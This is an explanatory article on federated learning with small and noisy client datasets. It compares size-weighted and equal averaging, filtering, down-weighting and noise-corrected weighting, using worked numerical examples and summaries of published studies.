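# Small, Noisy Datasets in Federated Learning: When Filtering Clients Helps and When It Discards Useful Data

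## How federated learning combines small and noisy datasets

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the parties who hold them. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. A client can be a phone, a bank or a hospital. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the method and designed it for phones, whose owners type and photograph things they would not want to upload. The method also suits hospitals, because a single hospital rarely treats enough patients with a given condition to train a good model alone, and privacy rules often stop it from sharing records.

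Some clients hold thousands of examples, while others hold a few dozen. Some have mislabeled data, and some have a few examples of something no other client has, such as a rare disease. A server that discards contributions it considers unreliable protects the shared model from bad data, but it may also exclude the only examples of that disease.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), one round goes as follows.

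1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current model parameters, w.
2. Each client divides its examples into small batches and makes one or more passes over them, adjusting the parameters after each batch so as to reduce the model's error.
3. Client k sends back its update, Δₖ, which is the difference between the parameters it ends with and the ones it received.
4. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to w, and the next round begins.

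With K clients, the last step is

w(new) = w + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + p_KΔ_K

where the weights p add up to one. McMahan and colleagues set pₖ = nₖ/n, where nₖ is the number of examples at client k and n is the total. The common alternative is equal weights, pₖ = 1/K. Size weighting is still the usual baseline: *FedOUI* (2026), a proposal for a different weighting, describes it as the main reference point in the field.

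The choice between size weighting and equal weighting depends on whether examples or clients should count equally. Size weighting gives every example the same weight, and if each client takes a single step using all its data, the result is identical to a training step on the pooled records. When clients are weighted equally instead, a patient at a small hospital has more influence on the model than a patient at a large one.

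### Four meanings of "low quality"

The server receives updates and, usually, example counts, but not the data. An odd-looking update can have several quite different causes.

A client with few examples can produce an inaccurate estimate even when nothing is wrong with its data. An estimate from 30 patients depends heavily on which 30 patients happened to be included. This random error, called sampling noise, shrinks as the dataset grows. If a single example has error variance s², the average of n independent examples has variance s²/n.

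Wrong labels, or label noise, can bias an estimate in a way that more data with the same fault won't correct. Suppose that 30% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and that a coding fault flips one label in five at random, in both directions. The recorded rate is then 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38, and as more patients arrive, the hospital's estimate converges to 0.38 instead of 0.30. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes two standard ways to simulate label noise. Symmetric flipping changes a label to any of the other classes with equal probability, while pair flipping changes it only to one similar class.

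Correctly labelled data can also differ between clients. Under label skew, clients differ in P(y), how often each class y occurs, but share the same P(x|y), the distribution of inputs x, such as scans, within each class. For example, a larger share of patients have tumours at a cancer centre than at a general hospital. Under domain skew, P(x|y) differs but P(y) is the same, as when two hospitals treat the same mix of diseases but use different scanners. A rare-data client is an honest client with correct data of a kind that is scarce or absent at other clients. Its update tends to point away from the others because its data are unusual, which is also why they are useful.

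Lastly, a client may send anything at all. Computer scientists call such a client Byzantine, whether the cause is accident or malice. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, lists hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging equipment and label-mapping errors alongside compromised machines as causes. The category therefore overlaps with label noise. Huang and colleagues class label flipping as a Byzantine attack, although the resulting data are the same whether the flipping was deliberate or accidental.

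### A worked example with four clients

To estimate how much harm a small client does through sampling noise alone, we can use four clients with 199, 172, 85 and 30 examples (486 in all), the sizes of four hospitals in a heart-disease dataset that Malkani analysed. We assume for now that they all draw on the same population and that each update is a plain average over the client's examples, so client k's update has variance s²/nₖ. Since the clients' errors are independent, the variance of the combined update is the sum of pₖ²s²/nₖ over the four clients.

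With size weights, each term becomes nₖs²/486², and the four terms add up to s²/486, the same variance that pooling the records would give. With equal weights, the sum is (s²/16)(1/199 + 1/172 + 1/85 + 1/30), or about s²/286. This is 1.7 times the variance with size weights, the same loss of precision as discarding 200 of the 486 examples.

| Examples | Weight by size | Equal weight | Share of the combined variance under equal weights |
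|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 41% | 25% | 9% |
| 172 | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| 85 | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| 30 | 6% | 25% | 60% |

Size weighting does well here because it is a special case of inverse-variance weighting, which researchers have long used to combine the results of independent studies. Weighting each study by the inverse of its variance gives the most precise combined estimate. When every example is equally noisy, the inverse of the variance for client k is nₖ/s², which is proportional to the size of its dataset. *FIVA* (2025) applies inverse-variance weighting to federated training on CT scans.

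In the same example, whether filtering (leaving out a client's whole update) helps also depends on how the clients are weighted. Dropping the 30-example client cuts the variance from s²/286 to s²/398 under equal weights, but raises it from s²/486 to s²/456 under size weights. In an experiment that starts from equal weights, filtering can therefore get credit for an improvement that size weighting would have achieved without excluding any client.

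Weighting by size leaves the smallest client with 6% of the average, whatever its examples contain. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns that when hospitals differ greatly in size, the small ones may be under-represented and the model may be biased towards the dominant sources.

Size weighting also offers no protection against label noise. If wrong labels shift a client's update by a fixed amount b, the average shifts by pₖb. Under size weighting, this shift is 0.06b when the wrong labels are at the 30-example client and 0.41b when they are at the 199-example client. Equal weights would give 0.25b in either case, so size weighting increases the shift when the large client has the wrong labels. Kuruzov, Vishovan and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Crowd the Right Question*, conclude that size-based weights can be arbitrarily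 far from the best ones when a site's quality is unrelated to its size.

### When the clients differ from one another

Four hospitals seldom draw on one population. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, worked out what happens when they do not. In the simplest version of their model each client wants to estimate its own average, and the true averages vary between clients with variance σ². If the clients share one size-weighted estimate, the expected squared error for client j is

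s²/n + σ² × [(sum of nᵢ² over the other clients) + (n − nⱼ)²] / n²

The first term is the sampling noise described earlier. The second is the error from sharing one estimate among clients that differ, and it is larger for small clients. With the four sizes above, the multiplier on σ² is 0.51 for the largest client and 1.20 for the smallest.

The smallest client still has the most to gain from joining the federation, because its error alone would be s²/30. By the formula, it does better inside the federation when s² is more than about 38 times σ², while the largest client does better inside only when s² is more than about 171 times σ². Donahue and Kleinberg describe a case where two clients have 5 examples each, a third has 25, s² is 10 and σ² is 1. Joining cuts the small clients' error from 2 to 1.55 but raises the large client's from 0.40 to 0.41.

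These expected errors are averages over the clients that might be drawn. Donahue and Kleinberg point out that a client whose true average is far from the others can have a much larger error than its expected error suggests. A client with rare data is in that position, and weighting by dataset size gives it little influence over the shared estimate.

### What local training adds

Both calculations treat an update as a simple average. Real clients take many small steps per round, and the number of steps grows with the dataset. With batches of ten and a single pass, the 199-example client takes 20 steps and the 30-example client takes 3. More steps produce a larger update, as *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (Gwardys, Wojciechowski et al., 2026) explains, so clients with more data can have more influence on the shared model even before the server weights the updates.

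Their experiments also show that the variance calculation does not determine which weights work best. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, among 20 simulated clients with different class mixes and sizes. A more elaborate way of combining updates beat size-weighted averaging by 0.78 percentage points, and equal weights did as well. On a collection of pet photographs, the elaborate method gained 0.52 points and equal weights did better still, though under a training procedure that left about a fifth of the images unused. Small clients with an unusual class mix may plausibly have contributed something that made up for their extra noise, but client size, class mix and number of steps all varied together, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

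Repeated passes over a tiny dataset also cause overfitting, in which the model memorises its few examples and does worse on new ones. In *Federated Learning from Small Datasets*, Kamp, Fischer and Vreeken (2021) gave 150 clients 64 CIFAR-10 images each. When the server averaged the models only every tenth round, accuracy reached 97% on the training images and 51.0% on new ones. Averaging every round raised accuracy on new images to 56.3%. Passing the models from client to client between averages, so that each model trained on many datasets in turn, raised it to 62.8%. All the clients had the same number of images, so weighting them by size was the same as weighting them equally, and the improvement came from changing how the clients trained.

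Averaging undoes some overfitting. McMahan and colleagues trained two copies of a digit-recognition model on separate sets of 600 images, until about when each began to overfit. When both copies had started from the same parameters, as they do in every round of FedAvg, their average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either copy alone. This result may not hold for the smallest hospitals, which have 30 examples rather than 600.

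### What makes a dataset valuable

None of this establishes what a client's data are worth. A direct definition is the accuracy lost when the client is absent:

value of client k for group G = accuracy on G with all clients − accuracy on G without client k

The group may be everyone, the patients of one hospital, or people with one disease. Malkani measured this kind of loss by retraining the model with each hospital left out in turn. The remaining hospitals went through their records in the same order each time, so that chance differences in training would not affect the comparison.

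A client with badly wrong labels can have negative value, meaning the model is better without it. A client with rare data can have almost no value for the whole population but a great deal for one group. Value also depends on which other clients are present. If two hospitals both hold cases of the same rare disease, losing one may do little harm, but losing both may do a lot. A server that assesses clients one at a time can therefore drop both because each looks dispensable on its own.

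Measuring the value of each client's data requires a separate training run for every client and enough trustworthy test data on the group in question. Enough test data is hard to get from small clients. In Gwardys and colleagues' pet-photograph experiments, each client held out only 21 to 59 images for evaluation, so a single changed prediction moved a client's accuracy by 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points.

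### Possible responses, and whom they help

Filtering removes a client's whole update, either for one round or permanently. Down-weighting keeps the update but gives it a smaller share of the average. *SP-CACW* (2026), an analysis of how a client should weight its peers, shows that a single calculation can produce both. The best weight falls steadily as a peer's noise grows and drops to exactly zero once the peer's systematic error passes a threshold. Robust aggregation rules, which replace the average with something less sensitive to outliers, such as a median, also reduce or remove a client's influence based on how far its update lies from the rest. A client can also repair its data by correcting or discarding suspect labels, then keep contributing with what remains. This helps a hospital with a coding fault but not one that has too few patients.

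Whether any of these helps depends on whose accuracy is measured. Accuracy is usually averaged over all users, which can hide a large drop at a small client. In Malkani's heart-disease data, the smallest hospital supplies 16 of the 254 test patients, so its accuracy could fall by 16 points while the average dropped by only one. A small client normally receives the shared model even if the server ignores its update, so a small hospital with bad labels may benefit from being excluded, but one with rare patients probably will not.

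The client with the least data does not always have the lowest accuracy. In Malkani's experiment, switching from equal weights to size weights raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3% but reduced the lowest accuracy at any hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. The lowest accuracy was at a hospital with 172 training examples under equal weights and at one with 85 under size weights, not at the hospital with 30. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes some client selection methods that try to raise the lowest accuracy and others that try to even out accuracy across clients. It also describes inclusion policies, which keep clients that the server's ordinary criteria would reject but whose limited data is valuable, for instance because it comes from an under-represented demographic group.

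The average already weights clients by size, so the first question is whether removing or further down-weighting a client improves accuracy for the average user, for small clients or for the worst-served client. The second is whether a server that receives only updates and example counts can distinguish a client whose data harm the model from one whose data are merely scarce or unusual.

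## Which data to keep when each client's noise level is known

Deciding which clients to exclude is easier if we first assume that the server knows how unreliable each client's data are. *Learning from Data of Variable Quality* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2005) analyzes this case for a statistician who has several datasets and knows an upper limit on the corruption in each. Each dataset can represent one client's data, although the paper is not about federated learning.

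### Taking the cleanest data first

The task is to estimate the probability β that a coin lands heads. Pile i contains nᵢ flips of a different coin, whose probability of heads is within εᵢ of β. The statistician merges some of the piles and uses the overall fraction of heads as the estimate. Number the piles from cleanest to dirtiest, and let N be the number of flips in the first k of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from those k piles satisfies

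error ≤ (n₁ε₁ + n₂ε₂ + … + nₖεₖ)/N + √( ln(2K/δ) / 2N )

where K is the number of piles. The first term is the average corruption, in which each pile counts in proportion to its size. The second covers sampling noise and shrinks as the total number of flips grows. Neither depends on how the flips came out, so the statistician can compute the bound for every k in advance and choose the lowest.

A flip from a cleaner pile adds as much to N as one from a dirtier pile, and adds less to the average corruption. Skipping a cleaner pile and using a dirtier one therefore never makes sense, whatever their sizes. Crammer and colleagues also show that if part of a pile is worth using, all of it is. The only remaining choice is how many piles to use, starting from the cleanest, and the piles' sizes matter only for that choice.

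Their simulation used a fair target coin and eight piles. The last column below gives the bound for stopping at each pile, with δ = 0.05.

| Pile | Flips | Corruption ε | Bound using this pile and all cleaner ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.141 |
| 7 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
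| 8 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

The best choice is to keep the first five piles, which include the clean pile of 10 flips but not the pile of 10,000 flips from a coin that always lands heads. Over 1,000 repetitions, Crammer and colleagues found that four piles did best in practice, though the difference from five was negligible. The bound is loose, since a direct calculation gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.037 with five piles, about half the bound.

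Keeping the smallest pile makes little difference, however. It supplies 10 of the 2,160 flips in the merged estimate, or 0.5%, and dropping it would raise the bound only from 0.0724 to 0.0727. In effect, the rule filters the piles and then weights the remaining ones by size.

Whether a pile is worth using also depends on which other piles are available. If piles 1 and 6 were the only two, adding pile 6 would cut the bound from 0.47 to 0.23, because an estimate from 10 flips is worse than one that is off by 0.2. A server with very little clean data should therefore keep some noisy clients that a server with plenty should exclude.

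### The same rule for wrong labels

Crammer and colleagues then extended the rule to classification. Here, each label in pile i is wrong with a known probability ηᵢ, independently of the others. A classifier with true error rate e has an apparent error rate of e + ηᵢ(1 − 2e) on that pile. The gap between the apparent and true rates takes the place of ε, but it depends on e, which is unknown.

They avoid this problem by considering every possible value of e. For each value, the coin bound gives a range in which the classifier's apparent error on the first k piles should fall. Training selects the classifier with the lowest apparent error, so it cannot select one whose whole range lies above another's. In their illustration, a classifier with a true error of 0.1 must have an apparent error between 0.05 and 0.15. One with a true error of 0.2 could have an apparent error as low as 0.12, so training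 might select it, but one with a true error of 0.3 cannot have an apparent error below 0.16. The guarantee for those k piles is therefore a true error of at most 0.2. The statistician repeats this for each k and uses the number of piles with the best guarantee.

Crammer and colleagues tested the method on strings of 20 random bits, where the correct label was 1 if more than ten of the bits were ones. The 12 piles ranged from 20 examples with 0.1% wrong labels to 5,000 examples with 50% wrong labels. The method stopped after the eighth pile, which had 1,000 examples and 10% wrong labels. Stopping there also gave the lowest error on clean test data, 0.018. The method used 3,670 examples and left out 11,500, about three-quarters of the total. They report that it generally works well when the clean piles are small and the noisy ones are large.

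### How many clean examples a noisy dataset is worth

The labels in the excluded piles still carried information. Crammer and colleagues trained on the labels without correcting for noise, but anyone who knows the flip rate can correct for it.

Take the hospital from the earlier example, where 30% of patients have a disease and a coding fault flips one label in five. If p is the true rate and r the flip rate, the expected recorded rate is q = r + p(1 − 2r), which here is 0.38. Solving for p gives the corrected estimate

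p = (q − r)/(1 − 2r) = (0.38 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.30

The correction removes the bias, but dividing by 1 − 2r magnifies the sampling noise. With n examples, the variance of the corrected estimate is q(1 − q)/[n(1 − 2r)²], compared with p(1 − p)/n for clean labels. When p is close to one half, so is q, and the two numerators are almost equal. Then n noisy examples give about the same variance as n(1 − 2r)² clean ones, so 100 examples with a 20% flip rate are equivalent to about 36 clean examples.

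The exchange rate is much worse for a rare condition, because the false positives soon outnumber the true cases.

| Flip rate | Clean examples that 100 noisy ones are worth, if half the patients have the condition | The same, if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81 | 25 |
| 10% | 64 | 12 |
| 20% | 36 | 4 |
| 30% | 16 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

By the formula for a balanced condition, the eight piles that the cut-off kept in the 12-pile simulation are equivalent to roughly 2,980 clean examples, and the four it dropped are equivalent to roughly 980. Only the last pile added nothing to these totals, because half its labels were wrong.

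Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, extended this reasoning to training a classifier. They replace the usual loss, the penalty for each wrong prediction, with a corrected loss whose average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels. They then weight each dataset so as to minimise a bound on the remaining error. If a positive label flips with probability ρ⁺ and a negative one with probability ρ⁻, the best weight for client i is proportional to

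nᵢ × [ (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) / (1 + |ρ⁺ − ρ⁻|) ]²

which they call the signal-to-noise ratio. When both kinds of label flip at the same rate r, it reduces to nᵢ(1 − 2r)², the same as for the balanced estimate above. Lopsided noise costs more: if 20% of positives flip and no negatives do, the multiplier is 0.44, compared with 0.64 if 10% of each flip. The proof covers kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and not the neural networks that most federated systems train.

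This weight is above zero whenever the flip rate is below one half, so the best weighting excludes no client. It can still give a client almost no weight. Scott and Zhang give an example with ten datasets of 100 examples, nine with 1% noise and one with 49%. Under equal weights, the noisy dataset makes the error bound about 15 times as large as it is under the best weights. The best weights give that dataset less than 0.01% of the total, so dropping it would do almost no harm.

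Filtering loses more useful information at moderate noise levels, and whether it helps there depends on the alternative. Suppose one client has 100 clean examples, another has 100 with randomly flipped labels, and the two classes are balanced. Dropping the second client leaves 100 clean examples. Correcting for its label noise and giving both clients equal weight is worth 106 clean examples if the flip rate is 20%, but only 55 if it is 30%. A noisy client can therefore do harm even after correction if the server gives it full weight. Down-weighting it is better than either option, since with the best weights the two clients together are worth 136 clean examples at a 20% flip rate and 116 at 30%.

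*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) proves a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from noisy labels, which limits the gain from keeping them. For 100 labels with 20% flipped, this bound equals the one for 60 clean labels. The paper's guarantee for the corrected loss, in the worst case over loss functions, corresponds to 36 clean labels. The paper leaves open whether better methods or better proofs would close this gap in general. Both bounds fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so enough noisy data can make up for any flip rate below one half.

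*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) derives inverse-variance weights for a related problem, in which several unreliable sources label the same examples. It first assumes the error rates are known, then substitutes estimates.

### Weights based on a trusted sample

Hospitals rarely know their flip rates, and their data can have problems other than wrong labels. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, assume that the server has a reference set, a small collection of trusted examples from the target population. They compare each source with this set by computing the discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a model's error on the source and its error on the reference set, across all models that training could produce. The discrepancy is large if some model does well on one dataset and badly on the other, whether because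 of wrong labels, broken scanners or different patients.

To estimate it for a two-class problem, they flip the labels in one of the two datasets and train a classifier on both together. A classifier that fits the combined data well matches the original labels in one dataset and gets them wrong in the other. A client can do this itself if the server can share the reference set. Otherwise the server can do it using gradients from the client, which are the directions in which the client's examples would push the model.

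The server then chooses weights αᵢ, which cannot be negative and must add up to one, to minimise

α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_Kd_K + λ √( α₁²/m₁ + α₂²/m₂ + … + α_K²/m_K )

where dᵢ is the discrepancy of source i and mᵢ its number of examples. The first part is the average discrepancy, and favours sources that resemble the reference set. The square root measures sampling noise and is smallest when the weights are proportional to dataset size. The number λ sets the balance between them, and Konstantinov and Lampert choose it by checking which value predicts best on held-out parts of the reference set. If λ is very large, the result is size weighting, as in FedAvg. If λ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the source with the lowest discrepancy, which is the reference set itself if the server trains on it too.

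They derived this from a bound that also includes a term for the model's complexity, which they leave out because they expect it to be similar for every source. That is reasonable for sources of similar size, but the usual estimates of this term are larger for smaller datasets, so leaving it out is less safe when one client has 30 examples and another has 199.

The best αᵢ in this minimisation is proportional to mᵢ(c − dᵢ) when dᵢ is below a threshold c, and is zero otherwise. The weight per example therefore falls linearly as discrepancy rises, reaching zero at c. In the coin example, with corruption in place of discrepancy and the same allowance for sampling noise, c is 0.072 and the same five piles keep a nonzero weight. The 10-flip pile's share rises from 0.5% to 0.9%, while the fifth pile's falls from 69% to 61%. These gradual weights improve the bound only from 0.0724 to 0.0717, so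 the simple cut-off loses very little in this case.

Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on 37,322 animal photographs with 85 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the animal is black. They set aside 7,322 images for testing and split the rest at random into 60 groups of 500. One group was the reference set. They corrupted between 0 and 59 of the others in one of six ways, including shuffling the labels, setting every label to 1 and blurring the images. They ran each combination of attribute, corruption type and number of corrupted groups 100 times, and counted a difference as significant only if the error bars did not overlap.

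With 10 of the 59 sources corrupted, their method was significantly better than training on everything in 115 of 510 comparisons and not significantly different in the other 395. With 50 corrupted, it was significantly better in 468. It was never significantly worse than training on everything or on the reference set alone. So when only a few clients are bad and all are the same size, filtering often brings no improvement that these tests could detect. The experiment cannot show how filtering affects small or unusual clients, because every source had 500 images and all the uncorrupted ones came from the same population as the reference set.

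*Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2021) adapts the approach to federated training without a reference set, using each client's average training loss in place of its discrepancy. The best weights have the same form, and a client gets zero weight if its loss is too far above the average of those the server keeps. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, half of them with shuffled labels, the method reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for FedAvg. Li and colleagues used a very large λ when all the data were clean and a much smaller one when some were corrupted, so the method in effect relied on knowing in advance whether any data were corrupted. They also assume that corrupted clients have higher losses than honest ones. A client with rare data can break that assumption, because a shared model trained on few similar cases will also do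 badly on correct examples of a rare disease.

### Where the assumptions matter

Correcting for noise removes the bias only if the server uses the right flip rate. Suppose the server believes the hospital's flip rate is 10% when it is really 20%. Its corrected estimate is then (0.38 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.35 instead of 0.30, and adding more patients will not reduce this error of 0.05. The error acts like the corruption ε in the coin problem, so excluding the client can again be right if the server has enough clean data from others. A server that has to estimate the flip rate from a few dozen examples can easily be this far off.

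The formulas also assume that errors occur at random within each class. If a hospital never recognises a disease that 2% of its patients have, and records all of them as healthy, only 2% of its labels are wrong, so its overall error rate makes it look like one of the cleanest clients. But Scott and Zhang's formula gives it zero weight, because ρ⁺ is 1 and ρ⁻ is 0. The hospital's labels contain no information about that disease, however many patients it has, although its labels for other conditions may be excellent.

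A third assumption is that all clients' errors are in the same direction. In the coin simulation every corrupted coin favoured heads, and the bound allows for that worst case by adding the errors together. If each coin were equally likely to favour heads or tails, independently of the others, the errors would partly cancel. The weights that minimise the expected squared error would then be inversely proportional to sampling variance plus ε², so every pile would get some weight. The 10-flip pile would get 2.1% of the total and the 10,000-flip pile 0.2%. Hospitals that make unrelated mistakes are closer to this independent case, while hospitals that share faulty coding software are closer to the worst case.

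### When the target is the small client's own population

The examples so far have had a single target, either one coin or one reference population. Changing the target can reverse the decision about which data to keep, even when all the data are correct.

The smallest of the four heart-disease hospitals has 30 examples, and the other three, treated as one group, have 456. Suppose the small hospital and the group each want to estimate how common a condition is, about half of patients have it, and the true rates in the two places differ by 0.2. The estimate of the group's rate has the smallest squared error when the 30 examples get about 1% of the weight. The best weight for them is 83% when estimating the small hospital's own rate, and their proportional share of 6% when estimating the rate across all 486 patients.

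The shared estimate would give the small hospital a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.09 from its own 30 examples and 0.08 from the best mixture. If the rates differed by only 0.05, the error would be 0.052 with the shared estimate and 0.047 with the best mixture, both much lower than the hospital could achieve alone.

*Learning from Multiple Sources* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2008) extends the same authors' earlier theorem to this situation. Each source now has its own correct answers, and a table of disparities gives an upper limit on how often any two sources disagree. To train a model for one source, the method ranks all sources by their disparity from it and merges the nearest ones, stopping where a bound much like the earlier theorem's is lowest. Each client therefore has its own ranking, and no single list of clean and dirty clients applies to all of them. A source has zero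 disparity from itself, so a hospital's own data come first when training its model, even if every other client ranks them last.

They illustrated the theory with 30 linear classifiers, each a random variation on one of three originals and with about eight training examples. As they added sources in order of increasing disparity, test error first fell, because eight examples are too few to learn from, and then rose as the sources became less similar. The bounds were again too high but had roughly the right shape. In another illustration, sources with plenty of data were merged with only a few close neighbours, while those with little data needed many, including more distant ones.

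Konstantinov and Lampert also experimented with Amazon reviews of 957 products, training a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each product in turn was the target, with 100 of its own reviews as the reference set and 100 from every other product. Training on all the reviews gave an average error of 31.2%, compared with 30.1% for training on the target's own 100. Using their weights reduced the error to 28.9%. The other products' reviews were not corrupted, and they helped or hurt depending on how much weight they got. Every product supplied the same number of reviews, so the experiment does not test what happens when the target has much less data than the others.

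In *Best-Effort Adaptation*, Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) studied that situation, in which data from a much larger population supplements data from a small target population. One of their motivating cases is speech recognition for groups of speakers with relatively few recordings. They measure how much data a weighted mixture uses by its effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights of the individual examples. For the small hospital above, the best mixture has an effective sample size of about 43 when the rates differ by 0.2 and about 280 when they differ by 0.05. Data from a very different group therefore helps little, even if that group is large.

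Their bound on the target's error also includes the discrepancy between the populations, multiplied by the total weight on the borrowed data. They prove that any guarantee covering every possible model must include this term, because for some model the gap between weighted training error and true error is about that large.

The same effect appears when a client trains its own model over many rounds. The cut-off rule in *SP-CACW* gives each peer i it keeps a weight proportional to (c − bᵢ²)/σᵢ², where bᵢ is the systematic difference between the peer's gradients and the target client's, σᵢ² is their random variance and c is the cut-off for bᵢ². *SP-CACW* compares methods on clients in two groups with different data. Ordinary federated averaging has an error term of b² that further rounds do not reduce. If the client instead averages only with the n₀ members of its own group, the error shrinks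 towards zero √n₀ times faster than if it trained alone.

If training a separate model for every client is impractical, a compromise is to train one for each group of similar clients. *Optimizing the Collaboration Structure in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2023) chooses the groups by minimising the sum of the clients' error bounds, which depend on how much data each group has and how much its members differ. It estimates the difference between two clients from how well a classifier can tell their data apart.

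How much a small client gains from a large one depends on how freely it can weight the other clients' estimates. Donahue and Kleinberg give an example with three clients that have 30 examples each and a fourth that has 300. Alone, each small client has an expected squared error of 0.333. If the three share an average and each mixes it with its own estimate, the error falls to 0.278. Adding the large client raises the error slightly, to 0.280, because the large client dominates the average. If each client can instead choose a separate weight for every other client, the small clients' error falls to 0.269 and the large client's falls from 0.0333 to 0.0325. In this example, no client gains by excluding another.

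## How much data it takes to judge a client

The weights in the previous section depend on each client's flip rate or its distance from a trusted sample. A server that does not know these has to estimate them from the client's own data, and the estimates are least reliable for the clients with the least data.

### Thirty examples and three hundred

Suppose the shared model misclassifies 10% of correctly labelled examples on a two-class problem. Each client runs the model on its own data and reports how often the prediction and the label disagree. A client with clean labels should report 10%. If 20% of a client's labels are flipped at random, the two disagree when the model is right and the label is flipped, or when the model is wrong and the label is intact. The expected rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

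With 30 examples, the clean client averages 3 disagreements and the noisy one about 8, but the counts vary enough to overlap.

| Remove a client with at least | Clean clients removed | Noisy clients missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 disagreements | 17% | 8% |
| 6 disagreements | 7% | 17% |
| 7 disagreements | 2.6% | 30% |
| 8 disagreements | 0.8% | 46% |

A cut-off of 7 removes few clean clients, but when noisy clients are rare, most of the clients it removes are clean. If 10 of 100 such clients are noisy, the server removes about 7 noisy clients and 2 clean ones. If only 2 are noisy, it removes between 1 and 2 noisy clients and between 2 and 3 clean ones.

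With 300 examples, the averages are 30 and 78, and a cut-off of 52 misclassifies fewer than 1 in 5,000 clients of either kind. Keeping both error rates below 5% takes about 70 examples. By that standard, the server could judge three of the four heart-disease hospitals but not the one with 30 patients.

The server needs many more examples when the noise is milder or the model is worse. It needs a little over 200 if 10% of the client's labels are flipped. If 20% are flipped but the model is wrong on 30% of clean examples, as it might be early in training, the expected disagreement rates are 30% for a clean client and 38% for the noisy one, and the server needs nearly 400 examples. If the model were perfect, any disagreement would mean a wrong label, and 30 examples from a client with 20% flipped labels would include at least one wrong label 99.9% of the time.

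### Wrong labels or difficult patients

A client whose labels are all correct may have patients who are harder to diagnose. If the model is wrong on 26% of them, the client's disagreement count follows the same distribution as the noisy client's. With 30 examples and a cut-off of 7, the server removes this client 70% of the time. With 300 examples and a cut-off of 52, it removes the client almost every time. More data makes this mistake more likely because the disagreement count cannot distinguish the two clients.

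A perfect model's predictions would differ from 20% of the noisy client's labels and from none of the honest client's. Using this difference to tell the two clients apart requires knowing the lowest error any model could reach on each client's data.

In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) worked out how much data this kind of knowledge requires. They consider k sources that share the same best classifier but have noisy labels. For each source, the task is to decide whether a given classifier is close to the best possible or worse by at least ε. In their basic case, the tester knows that the best classifier disagrees with 25% of the labels.

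Counting the given classifier's errors takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The other approach is to train a reference classifier on the source's data and compare the two, which takes on the order of d/ε examples. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If ε is 0.05 and d is 50, counting errors takes about 400 examples and training a reference takes about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

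Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no method needs substantially fewer examples than whichever of these two needs fewer. They also prove that testing k sources takes k times as many examples as testing one, even though the sources share a best classifier. Data from large clients can improve the shared model, but it does not reduce the number of examples needed to check that model at a small client.

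If the lowest possible error is unknown, as it is for the client with difficult patients, each source needs on the order of √d/ε additional examples. With ε at 0.05 and a more flexible family whose d is 10,000, that is about 2,000 examples, compared with the 400 needed to count errors against a known target.

### Whether more clients can make up for small ones

A federation of phones may have very many clients with a few examples each. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) examines whether having many sources can compensate for small datasets. It assumes conditions that seem favourable, in which nobody tampers with the data and the same classifier is best for every source and for the target population. The sources differ in how much their data reveal about that classifier.

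A noise parameter β, between 0 and 1, describes how costly it is to depart from the best classifier. When β is 1, a classifier that disagrees with the best one on some fraction of cases has extra error at least proportional to that fraction. When β is lower, the labels can be close to coin flips on some inputs, so a classifier can give the wrong answer there with little effect on its measured error. With m examples from the target population, the best achievable extra error shrinks roughly as

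m^(−1/(2 − β))

which is 1/m when β is 1 and 1/√m when β is 0.

An algorithm given a measure of how informative each source is could do much better by adding the right sources, and its error would keep falling as more of them were added. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that an algorithm given only the data cannot guarantee this when β is below 1. For any such algorithm, there is a collection of sources on which its error is no lower, up to a constant factor, than the target's examples alone would allow. With no target examples, that error does not shrink, however many sources there are.

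Their proof uses two inputs, an easy one and a difficult one whose correct label the learner has to discover. Every example from a good source shows the difficult input with its correct label. A poor source mostly shows the easy input, and it labels the difficult one correctly only slightly more than half the time. By chance, a few poor sources produce a dataset identical to a good source's except that every label is wrong. If poor sources vastly outnumber good ones, there are more of these misleading datasets than datasets from good sources.

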